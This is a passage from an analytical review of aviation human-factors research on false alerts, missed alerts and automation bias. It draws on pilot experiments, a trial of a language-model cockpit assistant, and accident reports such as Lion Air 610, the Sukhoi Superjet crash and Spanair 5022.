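Their caution made them less accurate. Even with the better cues, participants reached a sensitivity of at most 2.39, when obeying the cues would have given 3.03. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them check even when it is silent. Trust may also affect reliance less than it affects compliance. A statistical analysis in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* indicated that trust explained the link between false alerts and compliance but not the link between misses and reliance. People who know that a system misses things may decide to watch for themselves, however much they trust it.

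### Which error does more harm?

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alerts do more harm than misses, because they reduce both compliance and reliance and make people worse at the task the aid is meant to support. Two experiments with pilots had different results.

In Wickens and Colcombe's work with the traffic display, the higher threshold gave equal numbers of misses and false alerts, and the lower one gave four false alerts for every miss. Twelve student pilots used each setting while doing a tracking task that stood in for flying. The pilots who got more false alerts were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and tracked more accurately (an error of 244.7 compared with 273.7). The better tracking fits Meyer's account, because pilots can spend less time watching the traffic display when the alert misses fewer conflicts.

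Wickens and Colcombe also report that compliance fell, but their evidence is weak. Response times did not differ overall, although pilots with more false alerts were about a second slower when the tracking task was easy, and when the alert had a middle level for doubtful cases. With the ordinary two-level alert, both compliance and reliance were higher in the group with more false alerts.

The middle level was meant to help pilots decide which alerts to check immediately, but it had no general benefit. At the balanced setting, pilots tracked slightly worse with it, and they responded more slowly when the tracking was difficult. A more informative alert takes longer to interpret, which may cancel out the time it saves.

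The large gain in sensitivity is surprising because the alert itself was only slightly more accurate at the second setting (a d′ of 1.54 compared with 1.33). Wickens and Colcombe say they cannot fully explain it. They ran the two settings as separate experiments with only 12 pilots in each, so differences between the groups may have contributed.

The other experiment tested licensed pilots with an imitation of a machine-learned aid that drew boxes around other aircraft. *Pilots and Pixels* (Ellenrieder, Ellenrieder and colleagues, 2024) concludes that misses have a more pronounced effect than false alerts. The lead author's dissertation, *From Assistance to Empowerment* (Jourdan, 2024), contains the full results. The 74 pilots, who averaged about 2,300 flying hours, each watched three videos recorded from the cockpit of a simulated Cessna 172 and reported the aircraft they had seen, for a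 total of 222 scenes. In one video the boxes were correct, in another the system marked an aircraft that was not there, and in the third it missed a real one. For 35 of the pilots, the system also drew a fainter box when its confidence was low, as a simple explanation of its output. The other 39 saw plain boxes.

| | Correct boxes | One false detection | One missed aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, plain boxes | 87% | 8% | 8% |
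| Correct answers, confidence shown | 91% | 66% | 11% |
| Trust (1–7), plain boxes | 5.78 | 4.52 | 2.24 |
| Trust (1–7), confidence shown | 5.81 | 5.61 | 3.14 |
| Workload (1–7), plain boxes | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.18 |
| Workload (1–7), confidence shown | 4.45 | 5.21 | 4.49 |

With plain boxes, false alerts and misses harmed pilots' accuracy equally. Jourdan reports that pilots either gave the right answer or made the same mistake as the system, so 92% repeated each of its errors. Misses did more harm than false alerts only to trust, which the researchers measured after telling each pilot what the system had got wrong. A pilot who has just learned that the system missed an aircraft may be reacting to the danger as much as to the system's reliability.

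Showing the network's confidence helped pilots reject the false detection but barely helped with the miss, because a system can't draw a faint box around an aircraft it hasn't found. It also raised workload, but only in the scene with the false detection, where pilots had an extra box to judge. Showing confidence helps only if the network is less confident when it is wrong, and often it isn't. A bold box around a false detection could convince pilots more than a plain one would.

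The version of the aid accounted for 56% of the variation in accuracy, 73% in trust and 12.5% in workload. The analysis treated each pilot's three scenes as if they came from different people, but the main differences are too large for that to explain. A more serious limitation is that the pilots only had to look for aircraft. The experiment could not show whether false alerts distract pilots from flying or slow their responses over a long period.

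### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in what they counted as harm and in how much participants knew about the errors.

| Experiment | Errors compared | What participants knew | Which error did more harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, gauge | 32 false alerts or 32 misses in 80 trials | Which error to expect | False alerts |
| Wickens and colleagues, drone | 3 false alerts and 1 miss, or the reverse | Which error to expect | False alerts for detecting failures; possibly misses for the search task |
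| Wickens and Colcombe, traffic display | 10 of each, or 16 false alerts and 4 misses, in 80 encounters | That both could occur | Misses |
| Ellenrieder and colleagues, boxes around aircraft | 1 false detection or 1 miss in a scene | What went wrong, after each scene | Equal for accuracy with plain boxes; misses for trust |

Forewarning probably matters most for misses. In the gauge experiment, the students went along with only 5% of their aid's misses, while the licensed pilots with plain boxes went along with 92%. The students knew that their aid missed failures, and it missed four out of five, so they had good reason to read the gauge themselves. The pilots had no such warning about the scene in front of them. Crews on an ordinary flight are more like these pilots, because a good system rarely misses anything and nobody tells them when it is about to. The finding that misses do less harm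 therefore comes mainly from people who were already looking for them.

Base rates also affect the result. Conflicts were so common in Wickens and Colcombe's experiment that most alerts were true even at the lower threshold, so pilots usually had good reason to take them seriously. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the cry-wolf effect could be much stronger where danger is rare and most alerts are false. They also addressed a different question from Dixon and colleagues. With the two-level alert, the lower threshold in effect replaced six misses with six extra false alerts, and pilots did better. This does not show that a system with dozens of false alerts would do less harm than one with dozens of misses.

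Real detectors rarely trade false alerts for misses so evenly. Jourdan describes a neural network trained on real flight video to study how such systems fail. Raising its confidence threshold from 40% to 60% cut false detections by 56% and increased misses by 5%. Raising it from 60% to 80% removed 99% of the remaining false detections but increased misses by 21%. Even if a miss does far more harm than a false alert, the better threshold depends on how many false alerts each additional miss would prevent.

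The difficulty of the task determines how easily people can tell that the system is wrong. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, points out that most studies in which false alerts did more harm than misses used difficult detection tasks. A false alert prompts the person to check, so they may discover the error, but they may never notice a miss if the danger is hard to see. In an earlier study that Müller cites, both errors were easy to see and reduced trust by similar amounts.

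Consequences also affect how people judge an error. In Müller's experiments, participants rated a simulated AI that marked people near railway tracks. Where those people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings most, although Müller had told participants that the system could not take this into account. Pilots may judge a missed aircraft more harshly than a false box for the same reason. Their trust would then reflect how bad the outcome could have been, so it would be a poor guide to how often the system errs.

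The two errors can also occur together, as when an adviser ranks a bad airport above a good one. Müller cites an earlier fault-detection experiment in which an AI missed a fault and highlighted a fault-free area at the same time. Together, the errors reduced human performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the same holds for pilots, experiments that test one error at a time underestimate the harm of a wrong recommendation.

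### Do people stop responding to false alerts at work?

The best field evidence on the cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers, whose radar systems warn them when two aircraft may come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five facilities. They classified 47% of the alerts as false, and took a change in an aircraft's path as a sign that the controller had responded. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

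In this study 53% of alerts were true, close to the 56% in the gauge experiment, where false alerts slowed responses fourfold. Controllers watch traffic as their main task, so they often know about a conflict before the alert and can quickly judge whether it is real. The students had to leave another task and do mental arithmetic to check an alert. The cry-wolf effect may therefore depend less on the share of false alerts than on how quickly a person can check an alert. However, a comparison of five facilities can't show how the same controllers would have responded with fewer false alerts, and it could miss a small effect.

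Some alerting systems are much less accurate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control, which handles aircraft between airports, were nuisance alerts. They based the estimate partly on how often controllers responded, so it may count as nuisances some useful alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and judged 313 false.

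Controllers there had other tools for anticipating conflicts, including one that checked flight plans against each other and others that monitored whether aircraft kept to their route and cleared altitude. These tools can make up for a conflict alert that is almost always wrong. But *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that if false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers might start to ignore the other alarms too.

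Pilots work under different conditions from controllers. A crew that hears a terrain warning in cloud can't look out of the window to check it, and a pilot flying alone may be busy with a radio call when a traffic alert sounds. The controllers' results are most relevant to alerts about something the crew is already watching, such as an aircraft ahead in the circuit. The drone experiment is a closer comparison for alerts about something the crew has not been watching. In that experiment, false alerts delayed the first look by more than ten seconds.

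## Why do pilots accept wrong advice from a decision aid?

A traffic alert prompts the pilot to look outside, where a false alert may soon become obvious. But a decision aid that names the burning engine or the best airport gives the pilot an answer, and a pilot who accepts it may never look at the evidence behind it. Relying on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself is called automation bias.

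The bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong output when other available information contradicts it, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire message while its gauges read normal. An omission error is failing to deal with a problem because the system did not report it, even though the instruments showed it. Complying with alerts and relying on their absence are often sensible, so neither is an error in itself.

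In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, pilots accustomed to computerised cockpits flew scenarios with opportunities for both errors, including a false engine-fire message. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not been there. After a fire message, for example, a pilot might remember a high engine temperature. A pilot with such a false memory may sincerely report having checked the instruments, and did not knowingly choose the computer over them.

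### Proposed causes

Accepting the aid's advice saves effort. Mosier and colleagues describe automated cues as a shortcut that people use instead of searching carefully for information. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concludes that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not prevent it. Pilots would then be most at risk when they are busy, which is also when they most want advice.

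People may also give the machine too much authority, or treat the job as the machine's responsibility. Mosier and colleagues tried to counter this by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the researchers had made them so, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the pilots who felt accountable may simply have been more careful already.

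Pilots may also accept wrong advice because they start from the recommendation rather than the facts. A pilot who starts with a recommended airport tends to ask only whether anything on the screen rules it out, which *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) calls backward reasoning. In forward reasoning, the pilot works from the facts towards an airport and can come across an objection at any point.

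These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If people accept wrong advice mainly because they treat the aid as an authority, we would expect them to follow it even after seeing a reading that contradicts it. If they accept it mainly to save effort, we would expect most of their errors to come from not looking at that reading.

### Do people dismiss the evidence or fail to look?

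*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes five relevant experiments. In the first, 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and used a radio button to report whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. Skitka told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

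| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | – | 3.92 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions, although they could have seen that each one was wrong by glancing at another part of the screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

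The aid still improved the total score. It added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled properly and subtracted about 0.52 for each one it got wrong. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would do more harm than good once it failed on more than about one event in five. That calculation counts every error equally, but in flight one wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many prompt radio calls.

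The results fit poorly with a simple version of either explanation. The students with the aid did not track the target any better or find the experiment any easier, so there was no sign that they saved effort by not checking. They also underrated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. However, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it let them offload responsibility, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66.

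In Skitka's study, students who estimated that the aid gave a higher share of wrong instructions made fewer errors. This fits the expectation that people who notice a system's mistakes check it more. Skitka concludes that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this seems to reverse the result.

Skitka used a written scenario with a false engine-fire message to distinguish dismissing the evidence from failing to look at it. Seventy students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in a twin-engine airliner. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices, which varied in the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges and in whether the nearest airport was close or far away.

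Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The students averaged 0.01, so as a group they had no preference for the computer. They generally chose whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was. In a similar scenario about a car's warning computer, 69 other students averaged −0.01. Skitka infers that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they check them and discount what they find.

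This is reasonable evidence for the saved-effort explanation, but the written task left out most of what makes the real decision difficult. The students had unlimited time, were told each source's reliability as a percentage, and saw gauges that plainly contradicted the computer. In flight, the contrary evidence is often ambiguous, and a pilot who has already read "engine 1 fire" may take a flickering needle as confirmation. The averages also hide differences between students. Individual scores in the engine scenario clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

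### Does a second crew member catch the error?

If people err because they don't look, adding a second person should help. Skitka tested this with 144 students in 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. They did the same tasks as before, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. In the two-person crews, the "pilot" operated all the controls, and the "co-pilot" helped monitor the display while doing multiplication problems.

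Across all crews, participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, each out of six. Crew size made no significant difference to either. Two people who checked independently would have done much better. If each accepted 54% of the wrong instructions (3.25 out of six), both would accept the same one only 29% of the time, or about 1.8 out of six. The co-pilots must have checked too rarely, looked at the same things as the pilots, or kept quiet about what they saw. Skitka points to earlier research on social loafing, which found that people put less effort into a task when they shared it with others.

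In the journal version of the work, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also conclude that teams and people working alone were equally prone to both errors. Telling people to verify the aid's directives made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" on the display, but explaining the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors.

An airline crew differs from two students because the pilot monitoring has a defined duty to check, standard words for raising a doubt, and years of practice. Skitka mentions a related NASA simulation in which two-pilot crews also showed automation bias, so a second trained pilot does not remove the problem. The simulation had no one-pilot crews for comparison, so it could not measure how much the second pilot reduces the bias.

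### Is wrong advice worse than no advice?

The alert experiments in the previous section gave conflicting results on whether false alerts or misses do more harm. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) provides the best direct comparison of wrong and missing advice. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system rather than flying. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials and then failed without warning, either by giving a wrong diagnosis or by giving none.

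When the aid was correct, participants diagnosed faults faster and more accurately, with a lower workload. Both kinds of failure reversed these gains. Participants whose aid gave no diagnosis took longer and lost a modest amount of accuracy, while those given wrong advice lost much more accuracy. Wickens and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons of the two errors in decision aids had not separated the type of error from how much people expected it. In this study, the failure surprised both groups, as it would surprise a crew whose system had always been right.

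The result may be partly because missing advice was easy to notice. When a diagnosis normally appears and the screen stays blank, operators know they must make the diagnosis themselves. A crew would also notice if an airport adviser's list failed to appear. A missed warning gives no such sign, and the licensed pilots who were shown plain boxes around traffic accepted misses as readily as false detections.

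Wickens and colleagues recommend that a decision aid show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain. If its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, this would make some wrong advice more like missing advice.

### Recommendations for a diversion

Zhang and colleagues, from the research institute fortiss, LMU Munich, Airbus and other institutions, tested advice on a decision that airline crews really make. They recruited 32 professional pilots, two of them captains and the rest first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each pilot sat alone at a desktop simulation of an Airbus A320 with a tablet beside it. The tablet showed nearby airports on a map and in a table, with the runway, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

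- **No AI.** The plain table became available when the emergency began.
- **Recommendations.** Once the pilot had entered the type of emergency, the program ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow and red highlights showed where an airport barely met a criterion or failed it.
- **Continuous support.** The table and its highlights were available throughout the flight, and the program never recommended an airport. In an emergency the highlights changed to suit the problem, so that a 16-knot crosswind might turn red only after an engine failure.
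- **Both.** Pilots had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a formula, not a learned model. It scored each airport on each criterion, multiplied the scores by weights the researchers had tuned by hand, and added the results. An airport lost more points for failing a criterion than it gained for exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues argue that with so many criteria, the reasons for a recommendation were as hard to follow as a neural network's.

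Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. First, an engine failed during the climb out of Geneva, and the program recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a sensible choice. Next, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The program recommended Casablanca, which four pilots in a preparatory discussion had wanted to avoid. Finally, a power cut closed Hamburg about an hour before landing, and the program ranked Hanover first.

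Hanover was a bad choice because other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert there and fill the airport, as had happened in the real event behind the scenario. The program did not consider traffic. Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that it ignored anything the table did not show, and if a pilot asked about traffic, they replied that Hanover was running out of room. They therefore counted as over-reliant only pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic.

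The first two emergencies showed little about bias, because nearly all the pilots chose the airport the program recommended, whether or not they could see its advice. Thirty of the 32 chose Charles de Gaulle in one and 31 chose Casablanca in the other, including seven of the eight without AI. The pilots disagreed more about what to do when Hamburg closed.

| | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
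|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Average time saved in the engine failure, compared with no AI | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |

Recommendations alone led significantly more pilots into the trap than the plain table did (p = 0.02 on a one-sided test). The increases with continuous support (p = 0.14) and with both (p = 0.28) could be due to chance. The first result is good evidence that a recommendation can stop professional pilots from thinking of something they would otherwise have considered. The only two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had ignored the program's list and worked out their own options.

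The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared each version only with the plain table. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.30 for recommendations against continuous support (six pilots against four) and about 0.16 for recommendations against the combined version (six against three). The gap is also smaller in the second row of the table, because one pilot with continuous support avoided Hanover for reasons unrelated to traffic. Only three of the eight pilots with continuous support gave the reason that the program had left out, compared with two of the eight with recommendations.

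Continuous support could mislead pilots without recommending anything. The program marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red. Pilots who saw the same information in a plain table dismissed it in a few words or did not mention it. Many who saw the red mark found it hard to ignore, even though they considered the runway safe, and one said it had made him look more closely at Hanover. A coloured warning is a mild form of advice, and the threshold that triggers it can also be wrong.

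### Did the recommendations at least save time?

In the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the plain table, although the difference for recommendations alone was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066). Recommendations were no faster than continuous support. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone (p = 0.073), but the choice of airport mattered far more, because Casablanca was about ten minutes closer than Faro in Portugal, the main alternative. In the Hamburg closure, where nobody was in a hurry, decision times did not differ between versions.

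Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to what pilots did before the emergency. Many of those with both versions had already chosen Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had not prepared had to start checking the recommendation when it appeared, which used up the time it was meant to save. Preparation helped less in the other two scenarios. In one, dealing with the failed engine took several minutes, while the aircraft flew on. In the other, pilots on the way to Hamburg had prepared for an urgent landing but not for a closed destination.

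Pilots may also trust a recommendation too much when it confirms a choice they have already made. Pilots could edit the program's criteria, and when their favourite airport was not on the recommended list, some relaxed the criteria they thought unimportant until it appeared. They then took the new recommendation as support for their choice, although it partly reflected their own opinion. One pilot could not get his favourite to appear and reconsidered, which was a better use of the program. Another compared the ideal adviser to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport, because a first officer who hears it will tend to agree.

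Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small, that real crews have two pilots, and that the simulation lacked some of the tools and outside contacts available on a real flight. The main finding also depends on one scenario. Pilots who asked what their company wanted heard that it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so the program was not the only influence towards Hanover. The company's preference was the same in every version, though, and only one of the eight pilots without AI ended up at Hanover.

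### Language-model assistants

An assistant built on a language model can answer almost any question a pilot asks. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues compared such an assistant with their own system, LISA (the Lightweight Interaction and Storytelling Archive). LISA monitors basic flight data, compares them with reports of past accidents and near-accidents, and gives short warnings without being asked. The other assistant was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024. The researchers connected it to aircraft manuals, flying videos and runway information, and pilots could question it by voice or text.

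Twenty-three volunteer pilots, most of them private pilots, flew a simulated Beech G36, a single-engine aeroplane, out of Telluride in the Colorado mountains. At its maximum weight and in thin air at 39°C, the aircraft could barely climb. On the first flight the engine turned at only 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the only safe response was to abandon the take-off. None of the pilots with the general assistant abandoned it, compared with 80% of those with LISA.

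On the second flight the engine was healthy. Pilots had to avoid taking off towards rising ground and leave the flaps up, contrary to what most learn in training aircraft. They had two attempts. All the pilots using LISA climbed to safety, compared with 36% of those using the general assistant.

Nine of the eleven pilots with the general assistant did not consult it on the second flight. The other two received a wrong answer about the flaps and crashed. Claude had applied the usual rule for training aircraft to the G36, so its answer matched what the pilots probably already believed. Arnold and colleagues describe this as the worst outcome for such a system because it removed a doubt that the pilot was right to have.

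They also say that the assistant led directly to the two crashes, but this is harder to establish. Seven of the eleven pilots failed the second flight. If the two who consulted the assistant were among them, five of the nine who ignored it also failed. The wrong answer reinforced a mistake that many pilots were making anyway, so nobody can tell whether those two would otherwise have flown safely.

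LISA's advantage is large, but its short messages are only one possible reason. LISA drew on accident records, and the experimenters had modelled the scenarios on real accidents. It warned pilots about the runway and the flaps, while the general assistant could help only a pilot who thought to ask. No group flew without an assistant. Arnold and colleagues also left out pilots who refused to fly, although refusing was a safe decision. They did not test how pilots would respond to a false warning from LISA. One pilot deliberately ignored LISA's advice, but most seem to have acted on it promptly, and they might have followed a wrong instruction just as promptly.

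Claude 3 Opus is several generations behind current models, so its mistake about the flaps doesn't show how often a newer assistant would make one. Pilots' tendency to accept wrong advice may have changed less. When a model errs less often, its users have fewer reminders to check its answers, and the first wrong answer may come after a long run of right ones, as it did for the participants in the process-control experiment whose aid failed without warning.

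A larger trial tested a similar idea in flight. FlightGlobal describes an assistant from Stanford University's Intelligent Systems Laboratory that runs on an iPad and searches technical manuals and emergency procedures to help pilots diagnose faults. The article does not name the model behind it. Twenty-four students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through test scenarios with and without the assistant so that researchers could measure its effect on workload, decision-making and the diagnosis of ambiguous failures. The researchers tested cascading failures in a simulator at Stanford because these would be too dangerous to try in the air.

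The researchers were still analysing the results in January 2026 and planned to publish them in an academic paper. Because the same pilots flew with and without the assistant, the trial should give a clearer measure of the assistant's benefit than the LISA experiment could. It can also measure automation bias, but only if the assistant was wrong at least once, by design or by accident, when the pilots could have detected the error.

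## What have accidents and incidents shown?

All the accidents in this section involve conventional systems that follow hand-written rules. Investigators do not seem to have attributed any accident to a machine-learned system on the flight deck, but this is little evidence that such systems are safe, because hardly any crews have flown with one. The nearest equivalents are the two simulator crashes that followed Claude 3 Opus's wrong answer about the flaps.

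Accidents can still add to what the experiments show, because the crews were fully trained, nobody had told them to expect an error, and flight recorders timed events to the second.

| Accident | The error | From first warning to impact | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | False warnings and false nose-down commands from one faulty sensor | Almost the whole 13-minute flight | 189 |
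| Sukhoi Superjet, 2012 | True terrain warning that the captain took for a false one | 38 seconds | 45 |
| Spanair 5022, 2008 | No warning that the flaps were not set for take-off | 10 seconds, counted from the later stall warning | 154 |
| Air France 447, 2009 | True stall warning that stopped while the aircraft was still stalled | About 4 minutes 20 seconds | 228 |

### One faulty sensor, several warnings

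A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The Boeing 737 MAX measures this angle, called the angle of attack, with a vane on each side of the nose. A program called MCAS used only one vane, and if the angle seemed too steep, it adjusted the tail to push the nose down. When Lion Air 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the left vane was reading about 21 degrees too high.

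Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*, an analysis written for pilots, shows that the captain's control column began to shake at take-off, warning of a stall. Flags for speed and altitude also appeared on the flight display. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS started to push the nose down. The captain trimmed it back up and MCAS pushed it down again, more than 20 times in all. He then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter the movements as fully, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

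The crew had evidence that the aircraft was not stalling, because the right-hand vane and the first officer's instruments were working properly. But neither the manuals nor their training described MCAS, and according to The Independent, the official report found that this made the problem hard to diagnose. Associated Press' *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) says investigators attributed the crash to a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

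The alarms here all had one cause, so together they were weaker evidence of danger than several simultaneous alarms can seem. Suppose an alarm is 20 times as likely when there is danger as when there is none. Two such alarms from independent sensors would multiply the odds of danger by 400. If both depend on the same vane, the second adds no information and the factor is still 20. A crew can allow for this only if they know which warnings share a sensor.

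The same aircraft had nearly the same emergency the day before. A third pilot, travelling on the flight deck as a passenger, helped that crew resolve it, and they landed safely. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) records that the crew's entry about the defect was incomplete and that nobody corrected the fault before the next flight. The next crew had to deal with the false output without knowing what had worked the day before.

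Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it activates only if both vanes agree, and only once in response to a wrong reading. Requiring agreement makes false activations much rarer and missed ones slightly more common. If each vane had a 1% false-alert rate and a 99% hit rate, and their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would give a false-alert rate of 0.01% and a hit rate of about 98%.

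### A true alert that the captain dismissed

In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight from Jakarta flew into a ridge of Mount Salak, although its terrain warning system worked correctly. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2012) by Indonesia's safety committee, the NTSC (also known as KNKT), gives the following sequence of events.

| Seconds after the first warning | Event |
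|---|---|
| 0 | "Terrain ahead, pull up" |
| 2–8 | "Avoid terrain", six times; the second pilot asks, "What is that?" |
| 10 | The captain switches the terrain warning off and suggests that the database may be at fault |
| 24 | Last moment at which an escape would have worked |
| 31 | A different system warns that the landing gear is not down |
| 38 | Impact |

The captain knew the system well. He had over 10,000 flying hours and had been the lead test pilot for its certification, taking part in nine test flights. But he had no idea there were mountains nearby, and the area chart from the briefing office showed no terrain. Two minutes before the warning, he had demonstrated the terrain display to a guest from a potential customer while the aircraft was pointing towards the flat coast, and the guest agreed that it was flat.

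The pilots also thought they were still flying a circle. The autopilot had turned to the heading the captain selected and was flying straight, while they talked about fuel consumption and then about the way back. Cloud probably hid the mountain. The controller had approved a descent to 6,000 feet, although the published minimum for the sector was 6,900 feet and rose to 13,200 feet further out. He believed the aircraft was a military one on a test flight. His radar had no terrain data for Mount Salak, so it gave him no warning.

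In these circumstances, it was understandable for the captain to suspect a false alert. If he thought there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of high ground ahead, a warning 1,000 times as likely near terrain as away from it should have raised his estimate to about 9%. He could still have reasonably believed that the warning was probably false, but a 9% chance of hitting a mountain is far too high to ignore when he could climb instead.

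Switching off the terrain warning also removed the best evidence that he was wrong. When investigators replayed the flight in a simulator, the navigation displays automatically changed to a terrain map, with a red block one to three nautical miles away. The map disappeared when they switched the warning off. Some older warning rules based on the radio altimeter stayed active, but that instrument measures height above the ground directly below, and the ridge was almost vertical.

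The system's manual gave pilots two instructions that were hard to reconcile. It required immediate action on a red warning but also allowed them to switch off the forward-looking function if they doubted its reliability. The captain switched the function off.

The 24-second figure may be too high, because the test pilots from Sukhoi and a Russian flight research institute who flew the simulation knew what was coming. Even so, the captain had up to 14 seconds left after he switched the warning off.

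NTSC attributes the captain's response to the crew being unaware of the mountains rather than to a history of false alerts, although the accident resembles a case of the cry-wolf effect. A pilot can dismiss even the first warning he hears if it contradicts what he already believes.

### A warning that never came

Spanair 5022, an MD-82, took off from Madrid on 20 August 2008 with its flaps and slats retracted. These surfaces extend from the wing to provide enough lift at low speed. A take-off warning should have sounded when the crew applied power, but the cockpit recorder did not pick one up. CIAIAC, Spain's accident investigation commission, approved the official report in July 2011. The English version is *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2022).

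The crew had correctly set the flaps to 11 degrees the first time they taxied out. They then noticed that an air temperature probe was reading far too high, at up to 104°C, and returned to the stand. Technicians disconnected the probe's heater and released the aircraft. When the crew taxied out again, they were running late and the flaps were at zero.

They had several chances to notice. During the checklist after engine start, the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi just as they reached the flap item, and they skipped it, so they did not compare the lever with the indicator lights. They also left the flaps out of the take-off briefing. In the final checks, the first officer read out "eleven", apparently the setting they had planned, and neither pilot checked it against the instruments. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots could remember readings they had expected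 but never seen, and here the first officer seems to have said the expected reading aloud.

The take-off run lasted 51 seconds. The stall warning began four seconds after the aircraft left the ground. The control column shook, and a horn and a synthetic voice sounded. The first officer asked whether an engine had failed, and the captain asked how to turn off the voice. They reduced power for about a second and let the nose rise further. The aircraft reached 40 feet and hit the ground ten seconds after the warning started.

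A missed warning can make the next true one harder to interpret. The crew believed that the flaps were set, and because the take-off warning had not sounded, they had no reason to doubt it. The second warning was true, but they had little chance of understanding it because a stall at that speed made no sense to them. An engine failure, which crews practise often, made more sense.

It is less clear whether the crew had been relying on the warning system. CIAIAC attributes the missed checks to poor use of the checklists and poor coordination after an interruption. Pilots can forget to set the flaps without thinking about the warning system at all. The accident shows what happens when a backup fails, but it is weaker evidence that having a backup made the crew careless.

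The same fault may have caused the temperature probe to overheat and disabled the take-off warning. The probe's heater should stay off on the ground, and one relay in the circuits that sense whether the aircraft is on the ground serves both the heater and the warning. Investigators examined that relay three times between 2009 and 2011 but could not reliably establish why the warning had failed. If the relay was at fault, the overheating was a sign that the warning was not working, but the crew and technicians treated it as a temperature probe problem for nearly an hour.

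The crew cannot tell from a warning system's silence whether it is working or has failed, so they have to test it. After the accident, the US regulator issued an alert, FAA's *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures (SOP)*, telling operators of this family of aircraft that their procedures must ensure that the take-off warning works.

### A warning that stopped when the danger grew

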